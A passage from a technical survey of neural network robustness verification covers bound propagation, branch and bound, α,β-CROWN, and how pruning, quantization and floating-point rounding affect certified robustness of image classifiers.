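The bound is usually looser than that. The upper line can be as much as −ul/(u − l) above the ReLU, which is 0.5 here, and this gap adds up over neurons and layers. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested CROWN on an MNIST network trained on attacked images, with a perturbation radius of 0.3. CROWN proved only 1% of 200 test images robust, although 76.5% survived a PGD attack.

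CROWN runs in polynomial time. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, its running time grows as m²n³, because it computes ranges for every layer and works back to the input each time. Doubling the width therefore makes it take about eight times as long, and doubling the depth about four times. Like interval bound propagation, it is sound but incomplete.

A linear programming solver can use both lower lines, 0 and z, together with the upper line. Its bound is at least as good as CROWN's for the same neuron ranges, but the solver is much slower and hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

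### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a hard problem into easier subproblems and bounds each one. It usually splits on an unstable neuron. In one subproblem the neuron's input z is at least zero, so ReLU(z) = z, and in the other z is below zero, so ReLU(z) = 0. The neuron no longer adds any slack in either subproblem. The lowest bound among the subproblems is a valid bound for the whole box.

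In the example, a single split at x = 0 is enough for interval bounds to prove that the margin is positive. If x lies between 0 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second outputs 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. If x lies between −1 and 0, the two neurons' output ranges swap and the bound is again 0.5.

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of one algorithm:

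1. Pick an unsettled subproblem and split it.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each part, and look for an actual input there with a low margin.
3. If some input has a negative margin, stop and return it as a counterexample.
4. Discard every part whose lower bound is above zero.
5. Repeat until no parts remain, which proves the network robust.

With k unstable neurons, there are at most 2^k combinations of splits. Once a subproblem has fixed every unstable neuron, the network is linear on that subproblem and a linear program finds its exact minimum. The method is therefore complete, provided the bounding step takes the splits into account. Its worst-case running time doubles with each additional unstable neuron. Ten unstable neurons allow up to 1,024 combinations, and fifty allow up to about 10¹⁵.

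A verifier can also split the range of an input value. Bunel and colleagues found this effective for small networks with few inputs but inadequate for large ones. Halving the range of one pixel out of 784 usually changes the bound very little.

The choice of which neuron to split also has a large effect on verification time. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the one with the highest estimate. A later rule, filtered smart branching, also tests the most promising candidates with bound propagation. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on a small CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the average number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

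### Mixed-integer encodings

For a small network, a user can leave the splitting to a general-purpose optimizer such as Gurobi. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unstable neuron y = ReLU(z) by a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. Stable neurons don't need this variable. The optimizer then minimises the margin subject to these constraints.

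The example has two of these variables, so it has four combinations. Setting them to (1, 0) leaves x between 0 and 1, and (0, 1) leaves x between −1 and 0. The smallest margin is 0.5 in both cases. The combinations (1, 1) and (0, 0) are possible only at x = 0, where the margin is 1.5. The minimum is therefore exactly 0.5.

If the binary variable a could take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding's inequalities would describe the same region as the linear relaxation. Optimizers use this relaxation to compute bounds while they branch on the values of a, so solving a mixed-integer encoding is another form of branch and bound. This method is complete, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

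Tight values for l and u make solving much faster. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with a symmetric range from −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average solving time on one MNIST network rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

### Why unstable neurons set the cost

A stable neuron adds no slack to the linear relaxation and never needs a split, so the difficulty of a proof depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, with a solving limit of 20 minutes per image. In the table, "certified" training means training the network to keep a bound on its worst-case error small.

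| Network | Training | ReLU neurons | Unstable (average) | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| fully connected, two hidden layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| fully connected, one hidden layer | certified | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

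The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with more unstable neurons took almost forty times as long to verify. It also took longer than the large network, which has ten times as many neurons.

The number of unstable neurons is not the only thing that affects the time, since the network in the last row took the longest with only 298 of them. The quick initial bounds could not rule out any of the nine wrong classes for that network, while they ruled out more than six on average for the two certified convolutional networks.

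In practice, verifiers can finish after examining far fewer subproblems than the worst case requires. With 121 unstable neurons, there are more than 10³⁶ combinations of splits, but the optimizer examined about two subproblems per image on average on that network. For at least half of the images, it examined none because the first bounds were enough to decide the result.

The number of unstable neurons depends on the perturbation radius and the network's weights. A larger radius widens every range, so more of the ranges include zero. Compression changes the weights and therefore the ranges, so it can make a network easier or harder to verify.

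### How α,β-CROWN combines the methods

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the combination of neuron splitting and bound propagation as the basis of most modern verifiers. The leading one is α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition. Its name refers to two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds. (This β has nothing to do with the constant that rescales scores in an attack.)

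The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. The first example never used a lower line, because both of its weights were negative. A network with the margin

m(x) = 0.7 + ReLU(x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x + 1)

shows why they matter. For x between −1 and 1, the second neuron is stable and equals x + 1, so the margin is 0.2 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x. Its true minimum is 0.2, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with its lower line αx gives the bound

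m(x) ≥ 0.2 + (α − 0.5)x.

The original CROWN sets α to 1 whenever u ≥ −l, which gives a lower bound of −0.3. With α = 0.5 the bound is 0.2, which proves robustness without any split. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient steps to find good slopes, much as an attack searches for a good input. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound wherever the search stops.

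The β values let bound propagation account for the splits. Suppose the verifier keeps α = 1 and splits the unstable neuron. In the half where x ≥ 0, the margin is 0.2 + 0.5x. Plain bound propagation still minimises this over the whole range from −1 to 1 and gets −0.3 at x = −1, which is outside that half. The verifier could shorten the range in this example, but a split on a neuron deeper in the network depends on many inputs at once and cuts the box at an angle, so the remaining region is no longer a box.

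Wang and colleagues subtract βx instead, with β ≥ 0. Wherever x ≥ 0, this can only lower the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

m(x) ≥ 0.2 + (0.5 − β)x.

With β = 0.5 the bound is 0.2 again. Each split neuron gets its own β, and gradient steps tune all the α and β values together.

The β values also make the method complete. Some splits contradict each other, for instance when one requires x ≥ 0.5 and another x ≤ −0.5. No input satisfies both, but plain bound propagation still computes a margin for the empty region. If that margin is negative, the verifier can neither discard the region nor find a counterexample in it. Xu and colleagues had to call a slow linear programming solver to detect such cases. With β values, the two constraints add β(0.5 − x) + β(x + 0.5) = β to the bound. Increasing β can therefore raise the bound without limit, which shows that the region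 is empty.

All these calculations are mainly matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, and a GPU can bound a large batch of subproblems at once. On the small CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, a verifier using a linear programming solver processed about 1,000 subproblems per case in an average of 2,368 seconds. With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN processed about 510,000 in 226 seconds, and the share of cases still unsettled after an hour fell from 36% to 6%. Each bound may be no better than the solver's, but the GPU computes several thousand times as many per second.

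On the MNIST network where CROWN alone proved 1% of the images robust, β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 70.5% robust, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. At most 76.5% of the images can be robust, so most of the gap between that limit and CROWN's 1% came from loose bounds, not from the network.

Recomputing the ranges of all hidden neurons after every split would be too slow, so implementations have usually kept the ranges from the first pass. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) added a faster update to α,β-CROWN. It uses the splits to cut away parts of the input box that are irrelevant to a subproblem, then recomputes the ranges from stored linear bounds. In one example this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem instead of 10. On some benchmarks the method reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96%.

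Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This version also adds linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states. For smaller networks, it can switch to a mixed-integer encoding that takes its values of l and u from α-CROWN.

### What the verifier returns

A complete verifier can prove that the network is robust at this input, return a counterexample (an allowed input that the network gets wrong), or reach its time limit and return "unknown". Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that more time lets it settle more cases.

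Unknown cases must not count towards certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues gave a mixed-integer solver ten minutes per image, tried a linear relaxation if that failed, and treated any image still unsettled as if an attack had succeeded. The competition's scoring also encourages caution, since a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

Most of these tools assume real-number arithmetic and ignore the rounding in the deployed program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can bound the real-number output correctly and still be wrong about the program that runs. Some developers address rounding, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the verifier PyRAT as sound under floating-point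 arithmetic. Rounding errors are usually tiny in ordinary 32-bit networks, but a quantized network rounds far more coarsely.

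## Whether pruning makes a network easier to certify

A pruned network is an ordinary network with real-valued weights, some of which are zero. The verifiers described above therefore work on it without modification, and a proof gives the same guarantee as it would for an unpruned network.

Several studies report higher certified accuracy after pruning. The pruned network may be more robust, or it may only be easier to verify because it has fewer unstable neurons or tighter bounds. Higher certified accuracy is useful either way, since the guarantee applies to the network that will run. But it is not evidence that pruning protects against attacks unless robustness itself has risen, and in several experiments robustness fell while certified accuracy rose.

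### What removing a neuron does to the bounds

The margin from the previous section, m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, has a true minimum of 0.5 and an interval bound of −0.5. Removing the second neuron leaves 1.5 − ReLU(x), whose true minimum is still 0.5, at x = 1. The remaining neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the interval bound is also 0.5. Both networks are robust, but interval bounds, the method that takes the least computation, can prove it only for the pruned one.

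Pruning can also make a network less robust without changing its interval bound. The other example, 0.7 + ReLU(x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x + 1), has a true minimum of 0.2. Removing its first neuron lowers the margin at x = 1 to −0.3, so the network is no longer robust. The interval bound is −0.3 both before and after pruning.

For input ranges with centre μ and radius r, interval bound propagation gives a layer output ranges with centre Wμ + b and width 2|W|r. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* that zeros in W make this width smaller. This holds as long as the other weights stay fixed, but retraining can make them larger. Pruning also moves the centre of the output range, possibly towards a wrong answer.

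A tighter bound does not necessarily mean a more robust network. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) study networks that control simulated robots. They prove that setting weights to zero cannot raise a certain upper limit on the reward that an attacker can take away. The limit is proportional to a product of weight-matrix norms, one per layer. They acknowledge that it can be loose and that further training can raise it again. The same product falls from 1.58 to 0.5 in the example where pruning destroys robustness, so the theorem proves much less than the paper's title claims.

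### Easier problems for the solver

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) tested the verifiers Marabou, MIPVerify and ERAN on pruned networks. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Each verifier had ten minutes for each of 20 problems (19 for Marabou) at ε = 0.1. No verifier solved more than one problem on the unpruned networks.

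They compared removing weights with removing whole neurons. For neuron pruning, they trained with a penalty on the scale factor that batch normalization applies to each neuron, then removed the neurons with the smallest factors and retrained. For their strongest pruning on MNIST, the table shows the number of problems ERAN solved and the network's robustness under a one-step gradient attack.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Solved by ERAN | Robust under attack |
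|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 0 of 20 | 32.2% |
| small, weights pruned | 112 | 5,290 | 14 | 34.6% |
| small, neurons pruned | 27 | 9,624 | 20 | 17.0% |
| small, penalty only | 112 | 52,896 | 20 | 20.0% |
| large, unpruned | 224 | 110,912 | 0 of 20 | 36.0% |
| large, weights pruned | 224 | 11,091 | 0 | 40.5% |
| large, neurons pruned | 44 | 19,256 | 19 | 15.1% |
| large, penalty only | 224 | 110,912 | 20 | 15.1% |

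Neuron pruning left almost twice as many weights as weight pruning did but helped ERAN much more. A complete verifier's work depends mainly on the number of ReLUs it has to encode, and weight pruning leaves most of them in place.

The "penalty only" rows complicate this explanation, since those networks kept every neuron and ERAN still solved all their verification problems. The penalty had apparently switched many neurons off already. Guidotti and colleagues found in the solver's logs that the problems from these networks and from the neuron-pruned ones had less than a quarter as many integer variables as those from the weight-pruned ones. So most of the benefit may have come from the training penalty, and removing neurons may have added little.

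These counts don't measure whether the networks became more robust, since a verifier can also solve a problem by finding a counterexample. Guidotti and colleagues also picked images for which the attack had the same outcome on every version of a network. According to the attack results, the four MNIST networks that became easiest to verify lost 38% to 58% of their original robustness.

On some of the sparse networks, MIPVerify returned values that were not numbers, and Marabou stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample existed, which would be a proof of robustness if taken at face value. Guidotti and colleagues suspected numerical instability and counted these cases as timeouts.

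Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, provide a cleaner case, because robustness under attack hardly changed in their experiment. They trained an MNIST network on attacked images and added further steps one at a time. A mixed-integer verifier then had 120 seconds per image at ε = 0.1. (For the first row they allowed an hour, and checked only 100 images.)

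| Training, each row adding a step | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 95.0% | 19.0% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the size of weights | 95.3% | 82.2% | 505 | 22 s |
| + weights below 0.001 set to zero | 95.4% | 89.1% | 503 | 12 s |
| + neurons that rarely switch made linear | 95.1% | 91.6% | 278 | 6.4 s |
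| + penalty on unstable neurons (RS Loss) | 95.1% | 94.3% | 101 | 0.5 s |

Accuracy under attack stayed at about 95%, so nearly all of the rise from 19% to 94% came from easier proofs. In the third row, pruning tiny weights left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged but halved the solving time, because the solver had about as many cases to check but each one involved fewer terms.

### Certified accuracy after pruning

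Li and colleagues go further, arguing that pruning generally improves certified robustness. They used a seven-layer convolutional network and removed the smallest 20% of the remaining convolutional weights in each of 16 rounds. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained again. They verified the network from every round, allowing β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier described earlier, 300 seconds for each of 200 test images, and reported the best one.

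They also designed a training loss that makes neurons more stable. It builds on the RS Loss of Xiao and colleagues, which for a neuron with input range l to u is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable, so minimising the loss pushes ranges away from zero. Li and colleagues' version, NRSLoss, is

−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²),

where γ is the neuron's batch-normalization scale factor, which they treat as a measure of its importance. A neuron with the range −2 to 2 has an RS Loss of 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. If its γ is 2, its NRSLoss is 0. The loss therefore puts less pressure on neurons that the network relies on.

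The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, in percent.

| Training | Pruning | Weights left | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| certified | none | 100 | 54.1 | not reported | 43.0 |
| certified | smallest weights | 13 | 61.0 | not reported | 50.1 |
| certified | smallest weights, RS Loss | 13 | 58.6 | not reported | 46.3 |
| certified | smallest weights, NRSLoss | 21 | 62.2 | not reported | 51.2 |
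| adversarial | none | 100 | 82.4 | 68.6 | 1.5 |
| adversarial | smallest weights | 3 | 62.2 | 55.4 | 23.5 |
| adversarial | smallest weights, NRSLoss | 3 | 60.7 | 51.0 | 25.0 |

After adversarial training, pruning the smallest weights raised certified accuracy by 22 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 13 points. The pruned network is almost certainly less robust than the original, but its certified accuracy is higher because the verifier could prove almost nothing about the original.

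The results for certified training are more favourable to pruning. Clean and certified accuracy both rose by about 7 points, but the share of correctly classified images with a robustness proof rose only from 79% to 82%. So the pruned network was mainly a better classifier, and it is unclear whether it was also more robust. Without an attack result, the original network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between its certified accuracy of 43.0% and its clean accuracy of 54.1%, a range that includes the pruned network's certified accuracy of 50.1%.

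The comparison also favours pruning because it sets the best of 16 pruned networks against a single original. Over five training runs, NRSLoss added an average of 1.1 points to plain pruning, or about two of the 200 images. At ε = 8/255 the gains were smaller: 29.3% without pruning, 29.8% with it and 31.5% with NRSLoss.

Having fewer unstable neurons doesn't guarantee higher certified accuracy. Li and colleagues measured less instability with RS Loss than with NRSLoss, but also lower certified accuracy. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the 50% of neurons with the weakest activations from an MNIST network. The share of unstable neurons dropped from 31% to 7%, but certified accuracy rose only from 0.1% to 4.2%.

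Their own method finds neurons that are both unstable and unimportant, and replaces the ReLU in each with a line ax + b whose slope and intercept are trained. This brought certified accuracy to 82.3% with 6% of neurons unstable. Pruning a neuron is the special case a = b = 0. On a small CIFAR-10 network, pruning the selected neurons raised certified accuracy from 37.4% to 48.4%, and using trained lines instead raised it to 50.4%, so choosing the right neurons seems to have mattered most.

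*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) refined the choice of neurons by targeting unstable ones with wide ranges and large outgoing weights. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, this certified 46.2% of images versus 35.3% for the earlier method, although the two networks had nearly the same share of unstable neurons. Accuracy under attack fell again, from 74.0% for the original network to 58.3%.

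### How much to prune

In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ResNet4, a small image network, on MNIST and on pictures of the surface of Mars, with or without frost. For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and pruned each at eight ratios from 10% to 80%. They removed the smallest convolutional weights, then retrained until test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars frost. They ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of 100 inputs per network. The table gives the average number of inputs proved robust, with the standard deviation across the ten networks.

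| Pruning ratio | MNIST, ε = 0.007 | Mars frost, ε = 0.0003 | Mars frost, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
| 10% | 44.8 ± 29.8 | 76.8 ± 6.5 | 34.8 ± 13.3 |
| 20% | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 77.6 ± 7.4 | 36.5 ± 12.8 |
| 30% | 53.7 ± 28.8 | 78.4 ± 6.8 | 35.8 ± 14.3 |
| 40% | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 50% | 54.7 ± 22.8 | 78.5 ± 3.9 | 33.9 ± 15.1 |
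| 60% | 44.2 ± 27.2 | 80.1 ± 4.7 | 38.9 ± 13.0 |
| 70% | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best pruning ratio is 40–50% for MNIST and 70–80% for Mars frost. Their abstract extends the Mars range to 90%, a ratio they did not test. On the Mars pictures, the best ratio was between 60% and 80% for radii up to 0.0007. At 0.0008 the unpruned networks did best, and at 0.0009 they tied with those pruned by 70%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even a radius of 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit picture.

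The MNIST gain could easily be chance. Pruning 40% of the weights added 5.4 proofs on average, but the standard deviation between networks was about 28. With ten networks on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 12.5, more than twice the gain. The averages also dip by 10 to 13 proofs at pruning ratios of 10% and 20%, which would be surprising if moderate pruning steadily made verification easier. The loss at 80% is unlikely to be chance, since it is 37.7 proofs, or 3.7 standard errors.

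For Mars frost, pruning at 70% gains 4.8 proofs at ε = 0.0003, or 2.4 standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence if 70% had been the only ratio tested, but it is much weaker because 70% was the best of eight ratios and the advantage disappears at larger radii.

The number of proofs varied surprisingly widely among the unpruned MNIST networks, even though they had the same architecture and nearly the same test accuracy. The random seed affected this number more than moderate pruning did.

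Even if the gain were reliable, its cause would be unclear. Le and Cao suggest that having fewer connections simplifies the verifier's search, but they don't report attack results or the number of unstable neurons. They also don't separate inputs for which the verifier found a counterexample from those on which it ran out of time. The pruned networks had extra training that the unpruned ones did not, and this alone might change how many inputs the verifier can certify.

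### An experiment that could tell the two apart

Reporting both bounds on robust accuracy already helps, as Tjeng and colleagues did for the MNIST network from the previous section that has one hidden layer and took 312 seconds per image. They set its smallest weights to zero without retraining, so extra training cannot explain the results.

| First-layer weights removed | Certified accuracy | Upper bound on robust accuracy | Undecided |
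|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69.2% | 85.6% | 16.5% |
| 80% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 0.8% |

At 80% pruning, certified accuracy rose by 12.5 points because the verifier reached a result on far more images, while the upper bound on robust accuracy barely changed. At 90%, the verifier found noticeably more counterexamples, and Tjeng and colleagues think the network had probably become less robust.

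If the pruned network's certified accuracy is higher than the original's accuracy under attack on the same images, the pruned network must be more robust, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. None of the comparisons in this section that report both numbers meets this condition.

A more sensitive test compares the two networks image by image, using a complete verifier and strong attacks on both:

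- If the original has a counterexample and the pruned network has a proof, pruning made the network robust at that image.
- If the original has a proof and the pruned network has a counterexample, pruning destroyed robustness there.
- If the original is undecided and the pruned network has a proof, the image became easier to verify, and its robustness may not have changed.

The difference between the first two counts, divided by the number of test images, estimates the real change in robustness. Undecided images could still change this estimate, so the experiment should run the verifier longer on them and report how many remain undecided.

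The unpruned control should go through the same retraining as the pruned network. The experimenters should also choose the pruning ratio on one set of images and report results on another, so that a ratio that scored best by chance doesn't inflate the reported results.

Studies should compare each pruned network with the network it came from. If results varied as much as Le and Cao's did on MNIST, comparing unrelated groups would take about 420 networks per pruning ratio to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5.4 proofs. About 42 pairs would be enough if the proof counts of the parent and pruned networks had a correlation of 0.9.

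## Why a proof about the original does not cover the quantized network

Ordinary verifiers can check a pruned network directly, but quantization also changes the arithmetic. The quantized network computes a different function from the original and may correctly handle an input that the original gets wrong. A proof about the original, completed before quantization, therefore guarantees nothing about the quantized network.

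### Rounding the weights

One example is a classifier with the margin 0.37·x₁ − 0.38·x₂ + 0.3, at the input (1, 1) with ε = 0.05. The table shows the effect of rounding its weights and bias to a few fractional bits while leaving the inputs unrounded.

| Fractional bits | Step | Margin | At (1, 1) | Worst in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real numbers | none | 0.37·x₁ − 0.38·x₂ + 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.2525 |
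| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5·x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25·x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.25 | 0 | −0.0375 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375·x₁ − 0.375·x₂ + 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2125 |

The classifier is robust with 1 or 3 bits but not with 2. With 2 bits, 0.37 rounds down to 0.25 and 0.38 rounds up to 0.5, because the midpoint is 0.375. Two terms that almost cancelled therefore no longer do. With 1 or 3 bits, both weights round to the same size.

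Counterexamples don't carry over reliably either. The 2-bit version fails at (0.95, 1.05), where the original is correct with a margin of 0.2525. Conversely, the earlier classifier with margin 0.83·x₁ − 0.60·x₂ fails at (0.61, 0.89), but its quantized version is correct there with a margin of +0.0125.

### Rounding the activations, clamping and overflow

A user could load the rounded weights into an ordinary verifier, but the proof would still ignore the rounding between layers. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, write the output of a quantized neuron with F fractional bits as

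x̄ᵢ = clamp(b̄ᵢ + int(2⁻ᶠ · Σⱼ w̄ᵢⱼ x̄ⱼ), 0, 2ᶠ · N).

Each bar marks an integer that represents a real number multiplied by 2ᶠ. Multiplying two such integers doubles the number of fractional bits, so the neuron multiplies the sum by 2⁻ᶠ, and int drops any remaining fraction. Clamping then keeps the represented value between 0 and a cap N.

They illustrate the effect with a small network whose weights need no rounding. One path through it multiplies the input 1.5 by 0.5, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 1.5. In real numbers, these steps give 0.75, 0.25 and 0.375, and 3 fractional bits give the same values. With 2 bits, the last value is rounded down to 0.25. With 1 bit, the first value is rounded down to 0.5, so the second becomes 0.5 and the last becomes 0.75, which is rounded down to 0.5. If the score of the other class lies between 0.25 and 0.375, only the 2-bit version gives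 a different answer from the original network.

Clamping can cause larger errors. Suppose the quantized network caps neuron outputs at 7, and a neuron that supports the correct class would reach 9 in the original. The quantized network passes on 7, so if the outgoing weight is 1, the margin falls by 2, regardless of the number of fractional bits. Giacobbe and colleagues avoided this difference by training the original with the same cap.

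Overflow happens when a sum is too large for the register that holds it. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, and three products of 127 · 127 add up to 48,387. A signed 16-bit register can only hold values up to 32,767, so this sum wraps around to −17,149, which turns strong evidence for a class into strong evidence against it. To rule this out, Giacobbe and colleagues allow 2B + log₂ k bits for a sum of k products of B-bit numbers, or 26 bits for 8-bit numbers and 784 inputs. A proof that assumes registers this wide does not hold for a chip with narrower ones.

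### How often guarantees and attacks carry over

Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often these effects matter. They trained an MNIST network with 890 neurons, counting the 784 inputs, and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits without retraining. The allowed change was one or two brightness steps per pixel. They checked the original with Reluplex, a verifier that assumes real arithmetic, and the quantized versions with a bit-vector solver, which models the integer arithmetic exactly. The table covers the 244 pictures for which every check finished. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows how often the quantized network was robust on pictures where the original was.

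| Bits | Accuracy | Both robust | Only original robust | Only quantized robust | Neither robust | Guarantees that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4 | 66.4 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 73 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 84.8 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 93 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 88.5 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 97 |
| 9 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 99.6 |

The overall share of guarantees that survive never falls as bits are added, but adding bits can make the network less robust on individual pictures. On some pictures, the 7-bit network was robust while the 9-bit and 10-bit networks were not. A proof for the 10-bit network therefore doesn't cover the 7-bit network, or the reverse.

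The large loss at 6 bits is mostly an ordinary loss of accuracy. Robust accuracy fell from 91.4% in the original network to 69.7% in the 6-bit version, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell almost as much, from 94.7% to 73.4%. Measuring test accuracy would have revealed that problem without a verifier.

A quantized network's average error may not reveal changes in its worst-case behavior. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the most that changing only a student's gender could change the predicted score. This was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, although the average prediction error hardly changed.

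Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020) report a more optimistic result in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. They used a verifier built on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The verifier covers the region around a picture with a list of altered pictures. If the original network classified the whole list correctly, they ran the list through an 8-bit version. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the 8-bit network also classified every altered picture correctly in 98.6–99.7% of those cases.

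Attacks carried over less well. The altered pictures that the verifier found to fool the original network also fooled the 8-bit network in 52.05% to 98.9% of cases. Duncan and colleagues conclude that quantization makes a network more resilient to transferred attacks and barely reduces its robustness.

The two studies disagree less than it seems. Giacobbe and colleagues also found that most guarantees survived at 8 bits (97%), and their worst losses were at widths that Duncan and colleagues did not test. Duncan and colleagues also used a weaker check. They only re-tested pictures generated for the original network and did not search for new ones that might fool the quantized network, so their 98.6–99.7% is an upper limit on the share of guarantees that survived.

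Quantization preserves nearly all guarantees yet breaks up to half of the attacks, probably because the pictures involved lie at different distances from the boundary between classes. A picture that passes verification usually has some margin to spare, so a small shift of the boundary leaves the guarantee intact. A search that changes pixels in tiny steps tends to stop just past the boundary, as the DeepFool attack does, so the same shift can undo its result. Consistent with this, the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that still worked on the quantized network rose from 52% with the smallest steps to about 90% with the largest.

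The experiment by Giacobbe and colleagues confirms that a network is not necessarily robust just because a counterexample from the original fails to transfer to it. The original network was not robust on 21 of the 244 pictures. Five of the counterexamples found for it did not work on the 10-bit network, but that network was robust on only one of those five pictures.

### Floating-point networks can break real-number proofs too

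Even an unquantized network rounds its sums. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The same terms in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 give 1. Software libraries add in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding error to refute proofs from a complete verifier. As a picture changes gradually from one where the network is robust to one where it isn't, the lowest margin in the surrounding box falls continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but smaller than the rounding error. They found such points by darkening ordinary pictures, then made tiny random changes to the worst input in the box until rounding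 changed the network's answer. This worked against all five implementations they tried, though not on every picture.

Jia and Rinard warn against compensating for the error by verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999, because no fixed safety gap is certain to exceed the error, especially if someone else chose the weights. Looser verifiers are less exposed to this error because they already reject borderline cases. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of 32 ordinary MNIST pictures but for none of the darkened ones.

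How much this matters depends on where the network comes from. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier that bounds how fast the margin can change with distance from the input. On three ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, a search found no test picture with a false certificate at the usual radii, only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. In 16-bit floating point, false certificates appeared at radii of up to 0.009.

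The result was different when Murray tampered with the weights by adding a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer (one million for MNIST, four million for CIFAR-10) and subtracting its effect in the output layer. This barely changes the real-number function but greatly magnifies the rounding error. The search then refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 7.9% of those on CIFAR-10.

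Szász and colleagues hid a backdoor behind the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Their MNIST network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Every verifier they tested missed a backdoor of this kind. A real-number proof with some margin is probably reliable for a developer's own 32-bit network, but it is not safe to rely on for a network from an untrusted source.

### Verifiers that account for rounding

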